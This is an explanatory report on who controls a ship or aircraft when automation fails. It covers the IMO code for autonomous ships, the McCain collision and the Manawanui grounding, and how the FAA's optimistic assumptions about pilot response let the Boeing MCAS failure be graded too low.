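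Only one place should be able to control the ship at a time, and it should be clear both on the ship and in the centre which place that is. Crews on conventional ships have been mistaken about what was controlling the ship. Confusion over which station had the steering contributed to the US destroyer John S. McCain's collision in 2017, and in 2024 the crew of the New Zealand naval ship Manawanui did not realise that the autopilot was still on.

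Designers of an autonomous ship have to define the conditions in which it can operate safely, such as the weather, the traffic and the quality of the communication link. The ship can continue normal operation after a fault in one system if the ship as a whole can stay within those limits. If it cannot, it should enter a fallback state that the designers have chosen and assessed in advance, and alert the people responsible for the ship. The fallback state should prevent harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea while the ship recovers. If the fallback state also fails, a contingency plan takes over. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time.

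A single fault should not reduce the capacity of the link between ship and shore. If the link fails or becomes too poor, the ship should enter a fallback state where necessary. After a security incident that cuts communications, the ship should be able to stay in that state until somebody restores secure control. If attackers compromise the remote centre, a separate mechanism should cut off the centre's communications and control, and another control location may then take over.

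The code does not specify which fallback state to choose. It requires anchoring equipment that works remotely or automatically in a fallback state, but anchoring does not work in very deep water. Stopping may be safe in the open sea but dangerous in a narrow channel, and holding position requires working engines.

### Replacing the person at the machine

On a ship without a crew, nobody can walk to the stern and work the steering gear, so the ship has to rely on duplicate equipment, a remote operator and its fallback states. The code still applies the SOLAS machinery rules, but an owner can ask the government that registers the ship to approve a different solution. The owner has to list each departure from the rules and use a risk assessment to show that the alternative is good enough.

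This arrangement has some advantages, because automatic systems can restore power faster than people can and a fire on an empty ship does not trap anybody. Under the code, the ship should also stay under control, or enter a fallback state, during and after a fire in any one compartment directly linked to its control.

A remote operator is still a weaker safeguard than an engineer at the machine. The operator's commands pass through the link and equipment on board, and a failure in either may disable both the automation and the operator's controls. An engineer at the local controls needs neither the link nor the remote controls, and can often see what is wrong and try to repair it. The code requires designers to consider events that affect several systems at once, and to rely mainly on independent safeguards. How independent these are in practice will depend on each design and on how strictly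 governments review it.

The code also sets few numerical limits for designers. SOLAS gives a rudder 28 seconds to move, while the code's standard for takeover is "ample time". Such general goals suit a technology that is still changing, and a fixed time might be far too long in a harbour and needlessly short in mid-ocean. But two governments could apply the same wording and accept very different standards.

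DNV's *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* welcomes the code as a common basis for approving ships after years of separate pilot projects, although risk assessments and national governments remain central. Shipping Australia is more cautious, noting that crews used to feel how the ship was behaving and deal with alarms on the spot. It asks whether anyone can still demonstrate safety once the operation is no longer centred on the ship.

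Seafarers' groups also pressed for changes before the code was adopted. In March 2025 the international federations of shipmasters and transport workers, the Nautical Institute and four European governments proposed a new draft of the chapter on people, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025). IACS (2026), the international association of classification societies, reports that negotiators finished many of the other chapters that June but did not settle the one on manning and training until October.

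Trials so far provide limited evidence about ships without a crew. IACS mentions long autonomous voyages by a large commercial ship, but the crew supervised them and could presumably have stepped in. Such trials can show how well the automation navigates, but not whether a ship can handle a serious failure with nobody on board. The code requires full-scale tests, which simulation may supplement but not replace, and the test plan should cover the fallback states.

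IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives the timetable for a mandatory code. In December 2026 the IMO's safety committee is due to set up a working group to plan a period for gathering experience with the voluntary code. Work on the mandatory code should follow in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. DNV calls 2032 the earliest date and reports that the committee may have to revisit it. The committee can adopt the mandatory code before the experience-gathering period ends, so the rules could become binding while governments are still collecting evidence on how well the voluntary ones work.

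## Why did two naval ships come to grief while manual control was available?

Maritime rules require that a merchant crew be able to steer and run the engine by hand, but they are less specific about how the crew will know what is controlling the ship at a given moment. Two naval crews had working manual controls but were mistaken about what was controlling their ships. On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned across the bow of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. On 5 October 2024 the New Zealand survey ship HMNZS Manawanui ran onto a reef in Samoa with 75 people aboard. Everyone survived, but the ship sank the next day. Investigators found no fault in the steering or engines that would explain either accident.

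### The destroyer's controls

About a year before the collision, technicians replaced the McCain's traditional steering controls with a computerised touchscreen system. *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, lists five places from which the crew could steer. Three played a part in the accident. The helm, on the bridge, usually controlled both the rudder and the engines. The lee helm, also on the bridge, could take over the engines so that the helmsman only had to steer. The aft steering station was mainly for emergencies.

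The system also had several modes. In computer-assisted mode, orders went through the steering computer, and moving control from one station to another took two people. Backup manual mode used analogue circuits instead of the steering computer, and any station could take control without the agreement of the crew at the station that had it.

The written guidance called for computer-assisted mode in normal operation, but the McCain and similar destroyers often ran in backup manual mode. The captain told the NTSB that manual mode gave a more direct link to the steering and the crew were more comfortable with it. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019), he did not mention the system's recent minor faults as a reason. A ProPublica investigation that gCaptain republished puts more emphasis on distrust of the system. The new system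 had produced many steering alarms, most of them false, and by March 2017 the ship's engineers were calling it "unstable". On either account, the captain preferred manual mode because it seemed simpler, although it lacked a protection that computer-assisted mode had.

### Three minutes in the Singapore Strait

At 04:36 the captain ordered the steering into backup manual mode. By 05:19 the McCain was making about 20 knots in one of the world's busiest shipping lanes, and the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the engines at the same time. The captain ordered the lee helm to take over the engines.

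The transfer of engine control began at about 05:20, and somebody moved the steering to the lee helm as well. The NTSB thinks someone at the lee helm station probably took it. *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a blog post that draws on the NTSB and Navy reports, notes that the two sailors involved both said they had been transferring only the engines. In computer-assisted mode, the mistake would have taken effect only if a second person had also acted.

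The wheel no longer moved the rudder, and at about 05:21 the helmsman reported a loss of steering. The helmsman had been holding the rudder a few degrees to the right to counter the current. Nobody at the lee helm knew that their station now controlled the steering, so nobody kept up the correction and the ship began to turn left. The tanker Alnic MC was on that side, less than 0.3 nautical miles (about 550 metres) away.

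The crew's response made the turn worse. The captain ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots. The throttles for the two propeller shafts normally move together, but the transfer had separated them, and the lee helmsman pulled back only the left one. Singapore's investigators found that, about two minutes before the collision, the left shaft was turning at 66 revolutions a minute and the right at 90. The extra thrust on the right pushed the bow further left. The ship was turning at about a quarter of a degree per second when the helmsman reported the problem, and at twice that rate by 05:23.

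Aft steering, in the stern, had control at around 05:23, the helm on the bridge regained it about 15 seconds later, and aft steering soon took it again. During this exchange the rudder swung 33 degrees to the left. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau describes the swing as a steering test. According to the US Navy's summary, Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the aft station was already set to 33 degrees left when it took control. The crew applied right rudder in the last few seconds, but the tanker hit the destroyer's left side just before 05:24. By then the McCain had turned about 50 degrees from its course.

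A button on the ship labelled as an emergency override to manual offered a quick remedy, and pressing it was the first step in the procedure for a loss of steering. The NTSB's findings, reproduced in full in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*, conclude that pressing it on the bridge would have restored control and probably avoided the collision. The helmsman thought the button would transfer steering control to the stern. The officer in charge of the watch skipped the step, believing that the system was already in backup manual mode, but *HRO 9k Collision at Sea* says it was not.

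The button's name may have contributed to the second mistake. The name described a mode, so an officer who thought the ship was already in that mode had no obvious reason to press the button. The crew needed to know that the button gave the steering to the station where somebody pressed it.

### Training on the McCain, and the Navy's changes

According to USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017), the Navy found that nobody on watch on the John S. McCain's bridge, including the captain and the second-in-command, had been properly trained to use the control console during a steering failure. The helmsman had joined the Navy that February and qualified seven weeks before the accident. The lee helmsman was on loan from a cruiser with a very different console. The ship's qualification process did not require either of them to show that they could transfer steering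 and engine control between stations.

ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* reports that the Navy's manual did not fully explain how to split steering and engine control in backup mode, or mention the button for ganging the throttles. Even the senior officer responsible for training standards on the bridge equipment did not understand how to transfer steering. The 14 people on watch had also averaged only about five hours' rest in the previous 24.

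After the collision, the Navy surveyed its crews and found that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) describes the plan to start refitting destroyers with physical throttles and a traditional helm within 18 to 24 months. Anyone near a pair of levers can see when one is further back than the other, so the refit directly addresses the throttle mismatch. It does less to address the transfer of steering, which depended on the mode.

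The NTSB recommended that the Navy keep these destroyers in computer-assisted modes except in an emergency, write procedures for shifting control and ganging the throttles, and make bridge crews demonstrate that they can use every function of the system. The Navy also introduced watch schedules that protect sleep. The Naval Safety Command still warns that qualifying on one version of a system may not prepare a sailor to operate another safely. In Marketplace's *For US Navy destroyers, old controls might be safer than new tech* (2019), the journalist Megan Eckstein explains that sailors change ships every two or three years and may find the controls in different places, or a touchscreen instead of the lever they are used to.

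### The survey ship that stayed on autopilot

The Manawanui was mapping the seabed near Sinalei Reef, on the south coast of Upolu, Samoa, before a meeting of Commonwealth leaders there. It steered with two azimuth thrusters, propeller units that swivel to push the ship in different directions. The crew could steer "in hand", with the thruster controls, or leave the heading to the autopilot.

The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry*, the main source for what happened, reconstructs the events from the bridge's voyage data recorder. The Court inferred from the thrusters' movements whether the ship was in autopilot or under manual control, since both thrusters moved under manual control, but in autopilot one stayed in line with the ship while the other made the corrections. On this evidence, the ship changed mode four times in about nine minutes. The last change, at around 18:13, left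 it in autopilot on a heading of 340 degrees, towards the reef.

The officer of the watch and the supervisor then talked about drills for machinery breakdowns. About a minute later, the officer tried to turn right, away from the reef.

| Time | What the bridge crew did | What the ship did |
|---|---|---|
| 18:14:47 | Ordered a turn to the right | Held its heading |
| 18:15:53 | Set both thrusters to 90 degrees and raised power to about 75% | Held its heading |
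| 18:16:43 | Ordered the thrusters astern at 80% power | Kept moving ahead |
| 18:17:00 | Raised power to 100% | Kept moving ahead, faster |
| 18:17:59 | The captain told the officer to turn instead of going astern | Hit the reef at 10.7 knots |
| 18:18:23 | Reported shutting down the engines | Thrust fell to zero |
| 18:27:40 | Switched off the autopilot | Thrusters began to respond |

The autopilot was holding the heading as it was supposed to, but the officer believed that the thrusters had failed. The ship sped up, so the orders for more power evidently took effect even though the orders to turn and reverse did not. At about 18:15 the ship was roughly half a nautical mile from the reef and moving at 6 knots. At that speed the crew would have had around five minutes before reaching it, but they had about three.

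The procedure for a thruster control failure began with switching from autopilot to hand steering. If that did not work, the crew had to take all thrust off the affected thruster. They did neither before the ship hit the reef. The captain reached the bridge about 40 seconds before the impact, and the officer of the watch reported that the engines were at full astern and the ship was not stopping. After the grounding, the crew searched for damage, dropped the anchors and tried the thrusters' backup controls without success.

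At 18:27:34 somebody on the bridge asked about taking the ship out of "auto". The crew did so within seconds, and the thrusters were responding normally by about 18:28. By then, nearly 13 minutes had passed since the first failed turn and almost ten since the first impact. Attempts to get off the reef failed, and at 18:46 the captain ordered everyone to prepare to abandon ship.

### The twelve contributing factors

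The Court found that human error caused the grounding directly: the crew put the ship on a heading towards land and did not disengage the autopilot. Its final report adds twelve factors that made the accident more likely:

- training and experience
- planning of the survey
- orders, instructions and procedures
- management of operational risk
- preparation of the ship and crew, which the Navy calls force generation
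- release of the ship for particular kinds of work
- supervision
- violations of existing rules
- haste
- leadership
- distraction or interruption
- "hollowness", meaning gaps in staffing throughout the organisation

Several of these factors relate directly to the crew's failure to recognise the mode. The Navy required an endorsement certifying that an officer understood that type of ship's systems and handling, and neither the captain nor the supervisor had one. The supervisor had not finished the thruster courses either. The officer of the watch had an endorsement, but the Court decided that the officer was not eligible for it because of missing courses. The ship had reported 20 personnel deficiencies against a crew of 45.

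The Manawanui was also poorly prepared, as it had not completed a work-up, the exercises that prepare a ship and its crew, since entering service. On the day of the accident, the crew had planned drills for engineering failures but did not hold them because the ship was so close to the reef. Postponing them was sensible, but the reef could equally have been a reason to hold them before starting the survey.

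Other factors explain why the ship was in such a dangerous place. The Court found no evidence that the Navy had approved the Manawanui for survey work, and nobody had loaded a navigation plan for the survey into its electronic chart system. The person who planned the survey was not qualified to do so. A better plan might have kept the ship far enough from the reef to give the crew time to find their mistake.

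Three naval officers now face a court martial over the loss. According to Baird Maritime's *Three Royal New Zealand Navy officers to face court martial*, the captain's lawyer says the captain denies the charges. The Court of Inquiry could not make findings of guilt.

### Opposite hazards in the controls

Both crews gave an order, saw no response and wrongly concluded that the equipment had failed. In fact, another station had control of the McCain's steering, and the Manawanui was on autopilot. Each crew had about three minutes before impact and could have fixed the problem in seconds. Instead, the McCain's crew made their ship turn faster towards the tanker, and the Manawanui's crew sped up towards the reef.

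However, the hazards in their controls were nearly opposite. The McCain's manual mode made it too easy to transfer control, because one station could take the steering from another without the helmsman's agreement, so choosing manual operation added a risk. On the Manawanui, the officer expected to have control when using the manual thruster controls, but using them did not switch off the autopilot.

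A good takeover control is hard to design. An autopilot that disengages whenever somebody moves a lever would have helped the Manawanui, but a careless nudge could also disengage it and leave nobody steering. Requiring two people to agree would have prevented the McCain's accidental transfer, but it might delay someone who urgently needs control. A reasonable compromise is to require a second person's agreement for routine transfers and give each station one clearly marked emergency control that always brings the steering to the person pressing it. The McCain had something close to such an emergency control, but the crew did not understand it.

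Clearer displays would help too, but adding an indicator may not. On a similar destroyer, NTSB investigators could see the displays of propeller speed and pitch from almost anywhere on the bridge, yet nobody on the McCain noticed for more than a minute that the throttles did not match. On the Manawanui, an alarm from the electronic chart began at 18:15:20, and nobody is heard commenting on it in the recording.

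The display should therefore be beside the controls a person is trying to use, and show who or what has control. A ship's control system could also compare orders with the equipment's responses. For three minutes, the Manawanui's recorder collected evidence that the thrusters were not following the bridge's orders. A system that detected this mismatch could have displayed "autopilot on" beside the thruster controls, which would have been more useful than another general alarm.

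Drills need to include the same uncertainty. If an instructor starts a drill by announcing a steering failure, people learn to respond to a known fault, but the crews in these accidents first had to work out whether there was a fault at all. They would have benefited more from practising with an unexplained lack of response, on the console they would actually use, until they habitually checked the mode and the controlling station. The SOLAS drill of steering from the compartment at the stern is valuable if the bridge controls have actually failed, but on the McCain, moving control to the stern was part of the confusion.

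### Were these failures of training rather than design?

Both official inquiries put most of the blame on people and organisations. NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the US Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures, and lists backup manual mode only as a contributing factor. The US Navy's 2017 report put more blame on the ship's crew, citing complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedures. Singapore's investigators also thought the crew probably lacked knowledge of the steering system because of poor training.

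There is a good case for blaming inadequate training for both accidents. Similar destroyers commonly used backup manual mode, so the mode alone can't explain why the McCain collided. On both ships, the first step of the emergency procedure would probably have restored control. A crew that had practised that step often enough might have carried it out even without understanding what had gone wrong. In the NZ Herald, the historian Sal Mercogliano attributes the Manawanui's loss to a lack of knowledge about how to disengage the autopilot.

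But the NTSB also found that the design of the McCain's touchscreen system made the crew's errors more likely. Training and design are hard to separate here, because a confusing console requires more training and the Navy was responsible for both. Better oversight might have produced both a simpler console and a better-prepared crew.

The Manawanui grounding provides some evidence that training was not the whole problem. Two other officers who came to the bridge had endorsements for the ship, and at least one had completed the thruster course. One arrived with the captain shortly before the grounding, and the other took over the thruster controls afterwards. Even so, the autopilot stayed on until 18:27:40. This is weak evidence about the controls, since both officers arrived during an emergency and had been told that the thrusters were not responding. But it suggests that a crew with the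 right certificates could also have taken several minutes to notice that the autopilot was on.

The Court's published recommendations concentrate on training, procedures, risk management and staffing, and do not cover the design of the bridge controls. The Court may have considered the controls adequate, but its emphasis on human error does not show that they were, since a display that is easy to misread can contribute to a crew's error.

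On balance, poor training and oversight explain more of these accidents than poor design does, particularly on the Manawanui, where the planning was bad enough to endanger the ship whatever its controls were like. Better controls would still be worth having, because training is hard to maintain in a fleet whose equipment varies. In the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025), the head of the country's navy, Rear Admiral Garin Golding, says the lack of common equipment and practice means sailors must constantly adapt to new procedures when they change ships. The US Navy has the same problem across many more ships.

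The evidence for particular design changes is weaker. The US Navy's surveys showed that sailors preferred physical throttles, but did not show that ships with them had fewer accidents. A better test would put trained and untrained crews in a simulator on consoles with and without physical throttles, transfer control away from them without telling them, and measure how long they took to get it back.

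## How do aircraft rules decide which functions are critical?

The crews of the John S. McCain and the Manawanui had about three minutes to work out who or what was steering. Airline pilots may have only seconds, and they can't stop the aircraft while they think. The manufacturer therefore has to estimate, before a design enters service, how bad each failure would be and how much the pilots could do about it. These estimates determine how reliable each system must be and how rigorously engineers must develop it.

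Section 25.1309 of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) airworthiness rules covers most systems on large aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one acceptable way to comply.

### Grades of failure

The manufacturer starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped working or worked wrongly. They call each result a failure condition and grade it by its effects on the aircraft, the crew and everyone else. The grade also depends on the phase of flight and the weather, because a fault that is harmless in cruise may be dangerous just after take-off.

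| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins or much more work for the pilots, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Pilots too overloaded to be relied on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
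| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

These limits are averages over the life of a whole fleet. Boeing's 737 Next Generation, the predecessor of the 737 MAX, had flown more than 190 million hours by November 2020, according to FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020). Over that many hours, a failure condition at the catastrophic limit would occur about 0.2 times on average, and one at the major limit about 1,900 times.

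Also, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

Probabilities suit parts that wear out or break at random, but a software mistake is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever the right conditions arise. Engineers also can't test a complex system in every possible state. The development assurance level (DAL) addresses such mistakes by grading how much work developers must do to show that the requirements are correct and complete and that the system meets them. The table uses the aircraft industry's usual letters, with A the most demanding. A DAL can't be converted into a failure rate because it describes the care taken in development.

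### Keeping the grades apart

A low grade is safe only if the function's faults cannot endanger the rest of the aircraft. Passenger entertainment normally has no safety effect, but a short circuit in a seat screen could start a fire. The manufacturer must show that such equipment, whether working properly or not, cannot harm the aircraft or the systems the aircraft needs.

Faults are harder to contain when functions share a computer. Partitioning gives each program its own area of memory and a guaranteed share of processor time, so a faulty program can't overwrite another's data or use all the processor time. Without effective partitioning, developers generally have to build every program on the computer to the highest DAL that any of them requires. IEC 61511 has a similar rule for ordinary functions inside an industrial safety system.

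For the most critical functions, designers also use redundancy, meaning more than one independent way of doing the job. The FAA lists many events that could defeat this redundancy, including fires, power failures, maintenance errors and the failure of a sensor that supplies several systems. Engineers also have to consider combinations of failures, since failures that are minor or major individually can be catastrophic together.

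A backup may also have failed without anyone noticing, as the overfill switch at Buncefield did. Suppose a catastrophe requires a hidden failure followed by a second one, and the chance that the hidden failure is already present is one in 1,000. The second failure must then occur no more than about once in a million flight hours.

0.001 × 0.000001 per hour = 0.000000001 per hour

Until recently, US regulations did not prevent the FAA from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure combined with one more fault could cause a disaster. The FAA's rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) took effect that September and requires manufacturers to limit this risk. Europe adopted similar criteria in January 2020.

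### Credit for the pilots

Engineers consider how pilots will respond when they grade a failure's severity. For example, a fault might push the aircraft's nose down and cause a crash if nobody responds. That failure is catastrophic, so the manufacturer must build the system to DAL A and ensure that no single failure can trigger the fault. If the manufacturer assumes that the pilots will quickly correct the fault, the remaining effect may be only extra work and a smaller safety margin, which makes the failure major. DAL C is then enough, the rules allow a single broken part to cause the fault, and the permitted rate is 10,000 times higher than for a catastrophic failure.

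The lower grade also requires less analysis. Under the current guidance, hazardous and catastrophic conditions usually need a detailed safety analysis, while a review of the design and the service record of similar equipment may be enough for a major one. An optimistic assumption about pilots can therefore lead to a system being reviewed without the detailed analysis that might have shown the assumption was too optimistic.

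Industrial plants estimate how likely operators are to make mistakes, but the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. If pilots can recognise the failure and the necessary actions do not overload them, analysts can assume they will complete those actions successfully.

A rough calculation shows how much this assumes. Suppose a fault occurs at the limit for major failures, once in 100,000 hours, and kills everyone on board unless the pilots correct it. If pilots failed one time in ten, as engineers assume for plant operators, the fault would cause a crash once every million hours, 1,000 times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures. To meet that limit, pilots would have to fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Trained pilots may well do better than plant operators, and many faults are much rarer than the limit allows, but one in 10,000 is a very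 demanding standard for people taken by surprise.

The current guidance attaches conditions to this credit. Manufacturers should verify that the system gives the expected warnings, and that crews will recognise them and can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. The response must not need exceptional skill or strength, and it should not replace proper design.

### What MCAS did

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, such as approaching a stall, the engines tended to push the nose up and made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

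According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS as originally designed activated only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) passed a threshold that depended on speed. The pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with electric trim switches on their control wheels. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

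Boeing first designed MCAS for medium speeds, then decided in March 2016 to extend it to low speeds to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so the stabiliser has to move further to produce the same result. Boeing's pilots evaluated the revised function in a simulator, and the company kept the existing hazard grades.

Repeated commands gave MCAS more authority than a single command suggested. According to the FAA (2020), each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount from its current position. Several commands could therefore add up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

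MCAS also used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If that sensor read falsely high, MCAS would push the nose down unnecessarily.

### Why Boeing graded the failure "major"

Boeing graded unintended stabiliser movement by MCAS, up to the most the function could command, as major in the normal flight envelope, the aircraft's range of speeds and manoeuvres in ordinary operation. The company told the NTSB that pilots would readily notice the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier control column, and could return to level flight with the column alone or with trim. If the movement continued, Boeing said, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it, which includes setting two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim motor.

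Boeing tested the hazard in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the bad sensor reading that might cause the movement. The test pilots therefore felt the nose go down without the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off. The NTSB also found no mention of those warnings in the safety assessment it reviewed.

Test-flight guidance allows a pilot at least one second to recognise a malfunction and one to three more to begin reacting. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from the aircraft manufacturers' association GAMA, reports that an international panel of regulators found that manufacturers seemed to use those figures to assume a correct response within four seconds. Unlike a pilot on a routine passenger flight, a test pilot knows which fault is coming and how to respond.

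The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found no studies that supported these times. It cited FAA research in which general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. In a NASA study, working airline pilots also took substantially longer than the times in the guidance, even for events they expected. The panel also found that the documents submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*).

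Boeing could rely on one sensor because it had graded the malfunction as major, and the rule against single failures covers only catastrophic conditions. If Boeing had graded the same malfunction as catastrophic, it would have had to prevent a single faulty sensor from causing it.

### Three flights with a bad sensor

The crew of a Lion Air 737 MAX encountered the problem on the aircraft's second-to-last flight. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started during takeoff and continued for the rest of the flight. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings also differed from the first officer's.

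After the flaps were retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots countered this and several more movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched the trim off again. The pilots then trimmed by hand until they landed.

On 29 October 2018 a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta with the same fault. They countered the first MCAS movements with the trim switches, and at one point extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. The Lion Air crews had also not been told about MCAS,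 according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

Nine days later, the FAA ordered a revised procedure that described the effects of a bad sensor and required pilots to set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight. MCAS stayed the same, so safety still depended on the crew's response.

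On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX left Addis Ababa, and its left sensor soon read 59 degrees higher than the right. After the flaps retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain began to trim against this movement about three seconds after it ended, some 12 seconds after it began, but only partly corrected it. He fully countered a second movement, and the crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them.

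But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. The cutout switches had stopped MCAS but also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. The recorder captured two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that somebody had turned the trim back on. MCAS acted again five seconds later and the nose dropped. All 157 people on board died.

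The NTSB found that the crews responded differently on each flight, and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. Three flights are too few to estimate how often pilots would fail, but two crashes in three flights are hard to reconcile with a failure rate of one in 10,000.

The fault also affected the pilots who were meant to correct it, making this a common-cause failure of both the automation and its human fallback. The bad sensor reading set off MCAS and also produced the false stall warning and conflicting instrument readings that made the problem hard to understand. Boeing's simulator test missed this because it reproduced the stabiliser movement without the bad sensor reading that caused it.

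### The seven recommendations

Under the 1988 guidance, FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A*, manufacturers could assume that pilots would respond appropriately, provided that the controls and warnings were designed to minimise crew errors. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several warnings at once could affect the response. In September 2019 it recommended that the FAA:

- require Boeing to consider every possible alert when a 737 MAX assessment assumes an immediate and correct response, and to improve the design, procedures or training where needed
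- require the same for all other large passenger and cargo aircraft types certified in the United States
- tell other countries' regulators about the problem and encourage them to check their own processes
- develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures
- revise its regulations and guidance so that manufacturers have to use those methods
- develop design standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots more clearly what has failed and what to do first
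- require such tools on large aircraft

The call for diagnostic tools was based partly on the loss of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. French investigators found that a series of failure messages had not helped the crew identify the blocked airspeed probes or find the right procedure.

### The redesign

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and does not use them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. This check would have blocked the false activations on all three flights, because the readings differed by at least 20 degrees.

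With two sensors, the system can detect a disagreement but not tell which sensor is right, so MCAS shuts off when they disagree. This is a reasonable safe state because the aircraft seldom enters the manoeuvres that need MCAS, and Boeing and the FAA tested the aircraft's basic stall behaviour with and without it. Losing MCAS is far less dangerous than having it act at the wrong time.

Other changes limit the harm if both sensors are wrong at the same time. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it must stop while the pilots still have enough control through the column. Boeing also made the two flight control computers check each other's stabiliser commands, after a review found a very unlikely computer fault that would have needed a timely response from the pilots. The fault had no known part in either crash.

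The FAA also set a stricter aim for the stabiliser system: after any foreseeable failure, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The new design relies much less on a fast response, but pilots still had to complete special training, including a simulator session, and Boeing added or revised eight procedures.

The FAA's independent Technical Advisory Board found the redesign compliant and safe. When the aircraft returned to service, four of the board's eight longer-term items were still open. One was to give the airspeed-disagreement alert an appropriate priority, so that pilots with a failed sensor would know what to do first.

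### The role of crews and maintenance

Design was only part of the Indonesian investigators' explanation. Their final report lists nine contributing factors, including poor crew coordination and maintenance lapses, according to AIN's *Lion Air Crash Report Cites Failures Boeing FAA and Crew* (2019). DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) also mentions inadequate pilot training.

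A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, and nobody caught the error. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* adds that the aircraft's log had no entry for the continuous stick shaker on the previous flight or for that crew's use of the runaway stabiliser procedure. An accurate entry might have kept the aircraft on the ground, or at least let the next crew know what had worked.

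Better pilot preparation could plausibly have prevented either crash. One crew landed safely with the same fault, so the malfunction was survivable. A crew that recognised it early, trimmed the aircraft properly and left the cutout switches alone would have had a good chance of surviving.

This argument still does not justify the grade, because a function should be graded "major" only if almost every crew can cope with its failure, including crews with average training flying with a badly repaired sensor. The Lion Air crew that landed safely recognised the problem only after several MCAS movements, and turned the electric trim back on once. The Ethiopian crash involved another airline and a much larger sensor error, and happened after the FAA had issued its revised procedure, so poor performance by one crew or one repair shop cannot explain both accidents.

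The FAA shared Boeing's optimistic assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. The Indonesian report, as described in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, says Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming a response within three seconds. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the original certification complied with the rules. The Democratic staff report for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure answers that two deadly crashes of a compliant aircraft prove the rules were flawed. It also blames Boeing's management and weak FAA oversight. The evidence supports the criticism of the rules at least on pilot response, because test-flight conventions had become design assumptions without research to support them.

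### Changes to the assumptions about pilots

A US law passed in 2020, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, requires manufacturers to use realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond. Manufacturers must base the assumptions on tests, analysis or other technical evidence, and take account of scientific consensus. The requirement applies to new and amended certificates for larger airliners, but only after the FAA issues regulations that follow from an expert review. The law also calls for evaluations with airline pilots of varying experience, not only test pilots.

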